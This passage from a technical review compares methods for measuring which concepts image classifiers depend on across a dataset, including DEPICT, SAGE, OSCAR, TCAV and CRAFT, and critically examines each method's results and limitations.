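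Goyal and colleagues tested this on photographs of bathrooms and showers, two classes that networks easily confuse. They pasted a cut-out object into some of the scenes and trained a network to tell the classes apart. They computed the exact CaCE by running the network on every scene with and without the object. When 60 percent of the bathrooms and 40 percent of the showers had the object, its effect on the bathroom score was 0.13, while the plain comparison gave 0.23. When 99 percent of the bathrooms and 1 percent of the showers had it, the effect was 0.69 and the plain comparison gave 0.84.

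For ordinary photographs nobody has both versions, so Goyal and colleagues estimate the effect with a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. Here both also receive the image's class and a label for the concept. There are two ways to produce the pairs:

- Draw a random code, decode it once with the concept and once without, and compare the classifier's outputs for the two images.
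- Encode a real photograph, decode it with the concept label flipped, and compare the classifier's output for the new image with its output for the original.

In the most biased bathroom dataset, where the exact effect was 0.69, random codes gave an estimate of 0.65 and real photographs gave 0.35. Using real photographs is still useful for explaining a chosen set of images, such as the model's mistakes. In one example, a network learned to classify faces as men or women from data in which 95 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men wore glasses. It gave a face with glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman, which fell to 0.40 after the autoencoder removed the glasses.

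The weak point is the generator, because it learns from the same kind of data as the classifier. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, it may add a car whenever it draws a bicycle, and the estimate will mix the effects of both. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the estimated effect of the class label itself is large and that the effect of a randomly assigned dummy concept is about zero. On coloured digits, they got 0.152 for the label, close to the maximum of 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy. A generator that fails these checks is probably unusable, but one that passes may still confuse two correlated concepts.

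Even an exact CaCE measures sensitivity, not reliance, because its formula does not use the correct labels. A watermark that adds 0.1 to every horse probability has a CaCE of 0.1, even if it changes none of the model's decisions. Positive and negative effects can also cancel. If a lamp raises the "home" score in rooms with a couch and lowers it by the same amount in equally many rooms with a desk, its CaCE is zero, yet shuffling the lamps could cause many errors.

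### Ranking concepts by editing photographs

Later methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step and can follow a written instruction. They produce more realistic pictures than autoencoders and can also edit existing photographs. DiffEx, which Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) introduced in *Explaining in Diffusion*, uses them to rank concepts by their influence on a classifier. If x is an original photograph, x′ is the same photograph after an edit that introduces concept s, and f is the classifier's raw score for the class of interest, then

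influence of s = average of |f(x′) − f(x)| over the photographs

The absolute value prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. But it also makes every accidental change to the score add to the influence, so even a concept that the classifier ignores may have an influence above zero.

A model that processes both images and text proposes the concepts, so nobody has to list them by hand. It arranges them in a hierarchy, such as "facial hair", then "beard", then particular styles of beard. Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx keeps only the most influential groups at each level, then tries their subtypes and keeps those that raise the classifier's score further. Kazimi and colleagues used DiffEx on a classifier of cats and dogs and found that adding a collar makes "dog" considerably more likely. They suggest that more of the dogs than the cats in the training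 data wore collars.

The DiffEx paper includes no test on models whose true dependence on each concept was known. In one of its studies, 35 people saw edited pictures of birds and chose which of four attributes best explained the edit. They were right 88 percent of the time with DiffEx and 53 percent with Grad-CAM. However, people in the DiffEx condition also saw the attribute's name, whereas those in the Grad-CAM condition saw a heat map. The study therefore shows that a name is easier to understand than a heat map, but it does not test whether the ranking is faithful.

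In another study, 50 people rated how well the edits changed only the intended attribute. The average rating was about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces. Kazimi and colleagues list unintended changes among the method's limitations because these changes can affect the classifier's score.

Much of the newer work explains individual images. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest realistic change to an image that would flip the prediction. They build a layer of named concepts into the diffusion model, so that a user can switch a concept such as "smiling" on or off, and they restrict the edit to the relevant region. Better edits of this kind could also improve dataset-wide rankings.

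### Shuffling captions and generating new photographs

DEPICT is a version of permutation importance for images, which Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DEPICT*. Its main idea is to shuffle concepts in captions, where this is as easy as in a table, and let a diffusion model turn the captions into pictures. To find out how much a scene classifier relies on couches, it works as follows:

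1. Write a caption for each test photograph that lists its concepts, such as "2 person, 1 couch".
2. Generate a picture from every caption, run the classifier on these pictures and measure its AUROC. This is the chance that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
3. Shuffle the couches among the captions, leaving the other concepts and the correct scene labels alone.
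4. Generate new pictures from the shuffled captions and measure the AUROC again.
5. Repeat the shuffle many times. The average fall in AUROC is the importance of couches.

Both measurements use generated pictures, so flaws in the generator affect both and do not count as importance. The method needs no access to the classifier's internals. It measures reliance, unlike CaCE and DiffEx, because it compares the predictions with the correct labels.

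Jabbour and colleagues state three assumptions: the captions must contain the relevant concepts in a form that can be shuffled, the classifier must perform about as well on images generated from the original captions as on the real photographs, and shuffling one concept must not change the others. To check the last assumption, they train a separate network to recognise the concepts. When they shuffle couches, this network's predictions should no longer match the original couch labels, but it should recognise chairs and televisions as accurately as before.

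This check covers only the concepts on the list. A caption such as "2 person, 1 couch" leaves out the walls, lighting and camera angle, so the generator fills them in. It may well put a couch in a living room and people without a couch in an office or on a street. Shuffling the couches would then also shuffle the rooms, and a classifier that relies on the look of living rooms would appear to rely on couches.

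### How well DEPICT recovers known weights

To find out whether DEPICT's rankings are right, Jabbour and colleagues used models whose true rankings they knew. These were concept bottleneck models, which first predict a score for each named concept and then compute the answer as a weighted sum of the scores. The true importance of a concept is its weight multiplied by the usual spread of its score. They tested three sets of models:

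- **Synthetic shapes.** Each picture contains some of six coloured circles and rectangles. There were 100 models with random weights.
- **Primary-feature models.** These 15 models distinguish homes and hotels from other scenes in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with labelled objects. For each model, Jabbour and colleagues selected training photographs in which one object, such as a couch, coincided perfectly with the label.
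- **Mixed models.** Six models each recognise one type of COCO scene, such as workplaces, and could use any combination of 15 objects.

They compared DEPICT with LIME and Grad-CAM. To rank the objects from the heat maps, they measured how much each map overlapped with each object's outline and averaged the overlap across the test images. The table gives each method's correlation with the true importance, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

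| Models | DEPICT | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.93) | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.76) | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) |
| Primary-feature | 0.73 (0.59 to 0.83) | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.30) | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.03) |
| Mixed | 0.35 (−0.05 to 0.66) | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.52) | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.50) |

DEPICT clearly did best on the first two sets. On the mixed models, which most resemble the classifiers people train in practice, its interval includes zero and contains all of LIME's interval. Six models are too few to show which method is better.

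The mixed models also exposed a problem with the generator. Jabbour and colleagues report that only three of the six passed the check for effective generation. The AUROC of the transportation model, for example, fell from 0.89 on real photographs to 0.76 on generated ones before any shuffling. They advise against applying DEPICT to a model that fails this check, but still report a correlation for the mixed models as a group. Their threshold also varies, since they accepted differences of up to 0.12 for the synthetic shapes but counted 0.11 as a failure for two of the scene models.

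A second reference ranking comes from shuffling the concept scores directly inside a bottleneck model, using real photographs and no generator. This separates the generator's errors from those of the method. DEPICT's correlation with this ranking was 0.98 for the synthetic shapes, 0.90 for the primary-feature models and 0.49 for the mixed models, where the interval (−0.01 to 0.79) again includes zero. DEPICT's ranking and this one both measure the fall in performance after a shuffle, so most of the disagreement between them must come from the generated images.

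Bottleneck models are also an easy case for DEPICT. Their predictions depend only on the scores of concepts listed in the captions, so a change in the wallpaper can affect them only if it changes one of those scores, whereas an ordinary network can use the wallpaper directly. Jabbour and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the primary-feature data, and DEPICT ranked the intended object first in the three they show. Without known weights, they could not check the rest of the ranking. The intended object also perfectly predicted the label, which made it an unusually strong cue for these networks.

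The comparison put the heat maps at a disadvantage. The overlap score divides the area the map and the object share by the total area they cover. Suppose a map covers 40 percent of a photograph, including a couch that fills 20 percent and a remote control that fills 1 percent. The couch scores 0.5 and the remote control 0.025, regardless of which one the model uses. Jabbour and colleagues also counted every part of a Grad-CAM map with a score above zero as highlighted, which makes the maps large and discards differences in intensity. Part of the near-zero correlation may therefore come from this conversion rather than from Grad-CAM. But LIME reached 0.73 on the synthetic shapes with the same overlap score, so the score does not rule out a good result.

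### Patient characteristics in chest X-rays

Age and sex have no outline on an X-ray, so overlap with a heat map cannot measure their importance. Jabbour and colleagues applied DEPICT to them using MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. They added the patient's age group, sex and body mass index (BMI) category to the start of each report and trained a diffusion model to generate X-rays from the combined text. They also trained three bottleneck models to detect pneumonia, each on data in which one trait (age over 60, female sex or a BMI above 30) was present in every patient with pneumonia and in no others.

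Shuffling sex reduced the AUROC of the model trained on the sex-biased data from 1.00 to 0.53, close to chance. According to the paper's main text, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.70 for the BMI model and from 0.85 to 0.59 for the age model. The supplement swaps these two starting values, so it is unclear which model's AUROC fell more.

All three models passed the generation check, but shuffling patients' age, sex or BMI in the text also changed how well the concept network could recognise lung opacity and lung lesions in the generated X-rays. The rest of the report can also interfere, for instance by mentioning the patient's original age. Jabbour and colleagues therefore conclude only that each model relies on the shuffled characteristic either directly or through correlated findings.

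## Adding up saliency maps across a dataset

Unlike DEPICT, saliency maps don't require captions or an image generator that works well on the dataset, and a program can compute one for every photograph. Many researchers have therefore tried to combine them into global scores.

### Three problems with a plain average

The simplest approach is to average the maps pixel by pixel. This fails when the object's position varies between photographs. For the ships discussed earlier, the average map highlights only the centre of the image.

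Scores can also be on different scales in different images, because researchers design saliency maps for comparing pixels within one image. Suppose a watermark scores 2 and the horse 8 in one photograph, while in another the watermark scores 0.09 and the horse 0.01. Adding up the raw scores gives the watermark 21 percent of the total, because the first photograph's scores add up to 100 times as much as the second's. Dividing each map by its own total first gives the watermark 20 percent in one photograph and 90 percent in the other, an average of 55 percent. But then a photograph whose class score hardly depends on anything counts as much as any other.

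Finally, signed scores can cancel when averaged, as opposite effects do in CaCE. If a lamp adds 0.4 to the "home" score in one room and subtracts 0.4 in another, the average is 0, while the average absolute value is 0.4. But absolute values have the same drawback as in DiffEx, because if the maps are noisy, even a feature that the model ignores gets a positive score.

### When the average has a clear meaning

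Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, have completeness, which means that the scores of all the pixels in a photograph add up to the difference between the model's output on the photograph and on the baseline. The scores of the watermark's pixels then add up to the watermark's share of that difference. These shares are in the same unit for every photograph, so their average is the watermark's average contribution to the output. This average depends on the baseline, and it doesn't show whether the watermark makes the predictions more accurate.

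SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, divides up the model's performance instead of its output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a set of features S as the amount by which it reduces the model's loss:

v(S) = (average loss with no features) − (average loss with only the features in S)

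SAGE handles missing features by averaging the model's output over the values those features could have. It then uses Shapley values to divide the total reduction in loss among the features.

Shapley values are linear, so the Shapley values of an average are the average of the Shapley values. SAGE scores therefore equal the average of local SHAP values over the dataset, if each local calculation explains the loss on that example rather than the model's output.

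A more common summary is the mean absolute SHAP value, which averages the size of each feature's effect on the output. For example, suppose the couch model from earlier outputs 1 for "home" when a photograph has a couch and 0 otherwise. Half of the photographs have a couch, so the model's average output is 0.5. SHAP gives the couch feature +0.5 when there is a couch and −0.5 when there is none.

Suppose SAGE uses squared error as the loss. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. A correct prediction has a loss of 0, so the couch feature gets 0.25 for that photograph. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1, so the feature gets −0.75. The model is right on 90 percent of the original photographs, which gives a SAGE score of 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.15. On the new photographs, where couches are equally common in homes and elsewhere, the model is right half the time and the score is −0.25.

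| Score for the couch | Original photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SAGE | 0.15 | −0.25 |

The mean absolute SHAP value is the same in both datasets because it measures sensitivity. SAGE measures whether the couch helps the model predict correctly, so a harmful effect in one photograph should cancel a helpful effect in another.

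SAGE also differs from permutation importance, which was about 1 on the new photographs, meaning no reliance. Permutation importance averages the losses after shuffling, whereas SAGE averages the predictions before computing the loss. Under squared error, a constant prediction of 0.5 has a lower loss than confident guesses that are wrong half of the time.

The television is harder to score, because it appears in the same original photographs as the couch but the model ignores it. If SAGE fills in missing features according to their correlations, as its definition requires, the television predicts the model's output as well as the couch does, and each gets 0.075. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises SAGE because it can give importance to unused features in this way. In practice, Covert and colleagues draw the missing values without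 regard to the other features. The television then gets 0 and the couch 0.15, but the calculation uses unrealistic combinations of features, as ordinary permutation does. Sarpong and Commey also warn against using global Shapley scores to choose which features to keep. The television's 0.075 doesn't mean that a new model would need it, since the couch carries the same information.

Covert and colleagues applied SAGE to MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, using each of the 784 pixels as a feature. SAGE gave high scores to the central region, while the permutation method gave many central pixels noisy negative scores. Removing one pixel and retraining barely changed the model's performance, so the scores from that method were meaningless.

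They also trained new models on random sets of pixels and compared each model's loss with the total importance of its pixels. The correlation was 0.487 for SAGE and 0.486 for permutation, so SAGE did barely better on this test despite its prettier picture. The test also measures how informative the pixels are to new models, not how much the original model relied on them.

MNIST digits are centred, so a given pixel position means roughly the same thing throughout the dataset. For ordinary photographs, SAGE would need concepts as its features and a way to remove every combination of them from an image. The methods below start from saliency maps of the model's output instead, so none of them measures reliance directly.

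### Averaging over a feature's own pixels

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, handle moving objects by averaging the saliency over the pixels that show a feature, wherever they are. If A(X) is the set of these pixels in image X, and g is the saliency map, then

m(X) = (1 / |A(X)|) × Σ g(X)ᵢⱼ, summed over the pixels in A(X)

Global saliency is the average of m(X) over a validation set, where m(X) is the saliency summed over a feature's pixels and divided by their area. A second network finds those pixels. Completeness lets the sum be read as the feature's contribution to the output, but dividing by area changes that meaning. If a small mark and a large mark each add 0.3 to the output, the small one gets a higher score. Pfau and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't depend on the scale of the saliency values. It measures the share of an image's most salient pixels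 that lie on the feature.

The researchers tested the method on 12,563 photographs of skin lesions with seven possible labels. Many photographs contain ink that marks where a doctor should take a biopsy. Ink appeared in 48 percent of the ordinary moles, 58 percent of the melanomas and 76 percent of the actinic keratoses, so a model could use the ink as a clue to the diagnosis. For comparison, they trained a second model on a selection of photographs in which 66 percent of each class had ink.

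If a model treats ink as evidence for particular diagnoses, the saliency of ink should differ between classes. As expected, the variance between classes was lower for the balanced model (0.003) than for the original (0.007). The difference was not significant (P = 0.33), but with only seven classes the test could detect only a large change. Pfau and colleagues add that the balanced model may still be biased in a way the maps no longer show.

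They obtained more direct evidence by replacing everything except the ink with a uniform colour. The original model kept its prediction for 52 percent of the images. The balanced model switched to "Other", the label for less common diagnoses, for 79 percent.

They also used the correct labels to measure the model's accuracy on photographs with ink saliency below a limit, which they raised in steps. As the limit rose, accuracy increased for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, and fell for the other classes. This suggests that the model treats ink as evidence for those two diagnoses. The correlations were strong, but the points were not independent because each set of photographs contained all of the previous one. When they analysed all classes together, some combinations of saliency method and averaging rule did not predict the model's errors at all.

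Comparing two models by their global saliency is also difficult. The balanced model and a third model, trained only on photographs with ink, had similar confidence distributions but significantly different saliency distributions. Pfau and colleagues conclude that each model's scores need to be normalised separately.

The method can follow a known feature through a dataset, but every systematic error in the maps carries over to its results, as do errors in finding the feature's pixels. A saliency method might highlight ink because of its sharp edges, whether or not the model uses it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues found this for watermarks in *Feature salience* (2026). Averaging over more photographs would reduce random error but would not remove this bias.

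### Comparing many named parts

Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that a global saliency of 15 for ink means little by itself, so they score many parts of each image and compare them. For a chihuahua, the parts include the eyes, ears and body. A segmentation model finds each named part, and a program computes its mean saliency, takes the absolute value and ranks the parts within the image. Ranking removes differences in scale between images. Because the absolute value is taken after averaging, positive and negative saliency values within a part cancel, so parts whose pixels mostly agree in sign tend to rank higher.

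Some parts are missing from some images. One option is to average a part's score only over the images where the segmentation model finds it, and another is to average over all images, counting the score as zero where the model doesn't find the part. If a watermark scores 0.5 in 10 of 100 images and isn't found in the rest, its average is 0.5 by the first method and 0.05 by the second. The first method is better for finding rare shortcuts, while the second also reflects how common the part is.

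Hinns and Martens tested this on photographs of horses and zebras, adding watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra pictures. They trained several networks with different proportions of watermarks and computed LRP maps for each. The watermarks stood out once at least 15 percent of the zebra pictures in training had them, but test accuracy changed little until the proportion passed 25 percent. The method may therefore detect sensitivity to a shortcut before the model relies on it much.

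The ranks are less useful for judging how much a network relies on the watermark, because a small change in rank can accompany a large change in reliance. At 25 percent, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3, and accuracy differed by 3.6 percentage points between test photographs with and without watermarks. For the network that depended entirely on the watermark, the rank was about 1.5 and the difference was 50 points.

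The result also depends on which parts are chosen and how well they are detected. In a test on 100 photographs of chihuahuas, six saliency methods ranked the parts largely the same way. Hinns and Martens warn that this similarity can be misleading, because their default ranking puts undetected parts last. All six methods used the same segmentation, so their rankings could be similar just because the segmentation found the eyes more often than other parts.

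### Grouping similar maps

The methods above can only score features that somebody has thought to name. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in the study of the horse photographs to look for unexpected features. SpRAy computes an LRP map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones. A person then inspects the groups, starting with the classes whose groups are well separated.

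For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. In one, the maps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, they highlighted the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. Averaging all the maps would have mixed these four patterns.

Individual heat maps had already drawn attention to the tags, but SpRAy also found a shortcut that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network's input had to be square, so a program padded the edges of rectangular photographs. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of heat maps highlighted it.

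They checked both findings by changing the images. Adding a source tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse", and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output for aeroplanes. These tests are much stronger evidence than the groups, because LRP could highlight a mark that the classifier doesn't use in many images, and SpRAy would then group those images.

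SpRAy compares maps by position, so it can split one feature into several groups, as it did with the tag. Hinns and Martens expect the same for any watermark that moves between images. A group's size also isn't an importance score, because it measures how often a pattern occurs, not how much accuracy depends on it.

### Shortcuts without a visible outline

Neural networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan, although doctors generally cannot point to the features that reveal it. A model might use sex as a shortcut to a diagnosis, but nobody could outline the relevant features in the image or easily recognise them in a group of heat maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with OSCAR, a method that compares three models: the model under investigation, a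 reference model trained for the same task on balanced data, and an attribute model trained to predict sex.

1. Compute saliency maps from all three models for every test image.
2. Divide each image into regions and rank them by their mean saliency.
3. For each model, take the median rank of every region across the dataset.
4. Use the reference model's ranks to predict those of the other two models with a straight line, and keep the prediction errors.
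5. Correlate the two sets of errors.

The result is called a partial correlation. A high value means that the investigated model differs from the reference model in the same places as the attribute model does. Multiplying the two standardised errors for a region gives that region's contribution to the correlation, and these contributions can be drawn as a map.

Achara and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair using images of 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours, 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. Its partial correlation with a gender model was 0.96. A similarly biased network for detecting fluid around the lungs had a partial correlation of 0.91 with a model of patient sex. As they made the training data more balanced, the networks became more accurate for the groups they had done worst on, and the partial correlation fell towards zero for X-rays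 and below zero for faces.

OSCAR can thus distinguish information that a network contains from information that affects where its saliency falls. A simple classifier could predict gender from the balanced face model's internal features almost as well as from the biased model's (AUROC 0.97 versus 0.98).

The correlation still doesn't show how much a model relies on the shortcut. Standardising the errors removes their size, so a slight shift towards the attribute model's regions can give the same correlation as a large one. Two models may also use the same region for different reasons. For example, one may use the mouth region to detect a beard and the other to detect lipstick. The significance test also shuffles regions as though they were independent, although neighbouring regions in a smooth heat map usually have similar scores. This can make chance agreement look rarer than it is.

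Achara and colleagues tested the regions by weakening those linked to gender in the face network and strengthening those linked to hair colour. With one architecture, accuracy for the worst group rose from 21 to 75 percent, while moving the same weights to random places left it at 21 percent on average. With X-rays, the same architecture improved only from 26 to 30 percent, and a second architecture got slightly worse. The regions were therefore useful for changing the face model's behaviour, but there is little evidence that they were useful for changing the X-ray models' behaviour.

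OSCAR also requires roughly aligned images, and a single map for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem by computing the contributions separately for each image and then grouping similar images, much as SpRAy does. An image can belong partly to several groups. The method makes two maps per image, one for regions linked to the shortcut and one for regions linked to the task.

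The groups help find errors. In one group of face images, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical examples, and most of these showed blond men, who were rare in its training data. Across five datasets, images from high-risk groups contained more of the errors than a random selection of the same size.

The evidence that the maps locate the shortcuts is weaker. A region's contribution is positive when both models rank it higher than expected or when both rank it lower, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A region can therefore appear on the shortcut map because neither model gives it much saliency.

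Achara and colleagues also measured the effect of covering one eighth of each image. Covering the task regions identified by the group maps reduced accuracy for all ten combinations of dataset and network, and in nine of them it reduced accuracy more than covering random regions did. If the shortcut maps are right, covering shortcut regions should narrow the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups of people or images, but it did so in only three of the ten cases. The covered patches may have confused the networks. Some shortcuts, such as the colour of a tissue stain, are also spread over the whole image, so a mask of this size could not remove them.

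## Testing concept directions inside the network

Even a concept without a clear outline, like "striped" or "purple stain", may produce a recognisable pattern in the network's activations, the numbers its units output for each picture. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that uses these patterns to measure how a class score responds to a concept.

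### How TCAV computes its score

To find out how much stripes matter to the class "zebra", TCAV works as follows:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer. If the layer has 1,000 units, each picture becomes a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures' points from the random ones. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector, or CAV.
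4. For each zebra photograph, compute how steeply the zebra score rises or falls as the activations move along the CAV.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs in which the score rises.

If f(x) stands for the layer's activations for picture x, h for the rest of the network, which turns them into the raw class score, and v for the CAV, then

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

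TCAV computes the same kind of derivative as a gradient saliency map, but along a concept's direction instead of with respect to a pixel. It uses the correct labels only to select the zebra photographs, so it measures how sensitive the model's output is to the concept rather than how much the model relies on it.

The example pictures need not come from the network's training data. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept with an image search engine and found that "arms" was more important than the other concepts. They also found that, in two widely used networks, red mattered for fire engines and the concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons.

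Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected from a random direction. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the test as a comparison with the scores of random concepts, whose "examples" are random pictures. At one layer, the test removed the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras. But with 500 runs, even a small, consistent difference from 0.5 can be statistically significant, so a concept that passes may still have little effect.

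### What the share leaves out

The TCAV score doesn't measure how strongly a concept affects the class score. Suppose moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score in all 100 zebra photographs, but at a rate of 0.01. Moving towards "grass" raises it at a rate of 5 in 70 photographs and lowers it slightly in the other 30. Stripes get a TCAV score of 1.0, the maximum, and grass gets 0.7. Kim and colleagues note that the TCAV score depends only on the sign of the effect and that a different measure could include the size.

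Counting signs also makes the score unstable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that a CAV varies less as the number of random pictures grows, but the TCAV score may not settle down if some images have zero sensitivity to the concept. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, explain why: when the true derivative is near zero, a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign, and each flip changes an image's vote from 0 to 1 or back. They replace these votes with gradual ones:

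vote = Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ is how much S varies with the choice of example pictures, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An image whose derivative is indistinguishable from zero gets a vote of about one half. Under their assumptions, the vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive. This makes the score more reproducible, but it still does not measure the size of an effect, because a tiny effect known precisely also gets a vote close to 1.

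A high score also doesn't mean that the concept explains most of what the network does. Yeh and colleagues point out that several tested concepts may be mildly related to a prediction while nobody has tested the main one. They describe a completeness score for a whole set of concepts, based on how accurately the class can be recovered from the concepts' activations alone:

completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

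A low completeness value suggests that the set of concepts is missing something, but a high value is harder to interpret because it only requires the concepts to carry the right information. If couches and televisions always appear together, the television concept alone can have a completeness of 1 even when the network uses only couches.

### Finding concepts without labels

TCAV users have to think of a concept and collect pictures of it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ACE that automates this. ACE cuts about 50 pictures of a class into segments of three sizes, enlarges each segment and runs it through the network. It then groups segments with similar activations, discards the outliers and computes a TCAV score for each group.

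When Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. A TCAV score alone could merely reflect this correlation, but they also pasted segments of the top concepts onto blank images, and jerseys seemed to be enough for the network to classify an image as "basketball". For 20 of the classes, the network classified more than 80 percent of such collages correctly. In another test, removing the five most important concepts made it misclassify over 80 percent of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. This test is closer to measuring reliance, although it also creates images unlike any in the training data.

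CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) introduced, replaces both the grouping and the TCAV score. It collects the activations for many crops of pictures that the network assigns to a class and arranges them in a table A, with one row per crop. It then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones without negative numbers:

A ≈ U × Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept's direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. A crop can therefore contain several concepts, whereas ACE assigns each segment to one group.

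To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by its own random number M between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs them through the rest of the network. If Y is the resulting class score, the importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

importance of i = E[variance of Y when only Mᵢ varies] / (variance of Y when all the numbers vary)

For example, if Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the first concept gets a Sobol index of 0.9 and the second gets 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the effect. TCAV would give both concepts 1.0, since both always raise the score. The Sobol index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score. If Y = 3M₁ − M₂, the second concept still gets 0.1, whereas its TCAV score would be 0. When concepts interact, each concept's index includes the interactions it takes part in, so the indices can add up to more than 1.

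Fel and colleagues compared the two scores by removing concepts in order of importance and recording the class score. The class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. This supports the Sobol ranking, but the comparison favours that ranking because the test changes the same concept amounts as the Sobol index does.

Both methods search for concepts only in pictures of the class, so they can miss features whose absence the network uses as evidence for that class. *What is Missing?* (2026) makes the same point about attribution maps, since such features rarely appear in images of the class. For example, a network might recognise homes partly by the lack of office desks, but ACE would find few desks to cut out of photographs of homes. TCAV could detect the effect through a score near 0, but only if someone chose to test desks.

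### Sparse autoencoders

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats concept extraction as dictionary learning, which means finding a set of directions that can be combined to rebuild the activations. Much recent work does this with sparse autoencoders. An encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any one picture, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the list. Each entry is a candidate concept with its own direction.

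These entries are hard to interpret. People usually look at the image patches where an entry is most active, but in vision transformers, a common type of image network, every patch receives information from the whole picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the most active patches were often not the ones that caused the activity. One entry that seemed to respond to an open mouth also depended on eyes and a nose, so they describe it as a "roaring face".

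A concept may also be spread over several entries. Klotz (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched entries to concepts that people had labelled and found that groups of entries consistently matched better than single entries. If "red beak" is divided among five entries, the importance of any one entry may understate that of the red beak.

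Even a well-understood entry can be active without affecting the output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent set of example pictures does not show that an entry influences the model's behaviour. Switching the entry off and rerunning the rest of the network measures its influence more directly. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) decomposes the units' contributions to the output rather than their activations. At intermediate layers, the resulting patterns covered the ImageNet classes better than patterns found in the activations.

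The choice of score can matter a lot. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared scores for language models, including GPT-2. In about a third of the selected cases, a gradient-based estimate predicted that switching off an entry would have a noticeable effect, while a probe, which reads information from the activations, implied little or no effect. The study did not test image classifiers, but anyone scoring importance in them also has to choose between measuring activity and measuring effect.

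### The coloured bars

The main objection to TCAV comes from an experiment by Goyal and colleagues. Each picture in their dataset contains one red or green bar, which a small network classifies as horizontal or vertical. The researchers could change the bar's colour without changing anything else, so they knew the exact causal effect (CaCE) of colour on the network's output.

When both colours were equally common in both classes, the network did not use colour, and TCAV correctly gave it no importance. When 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green, the network still did not use colour if it had enough training data. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's answer, so the true effect of colour was zero, but TCAV gave it the top score of 1.0. The table includes results for other proportions.

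| Horizontal bars that were red | Vertical bars that were red | True effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

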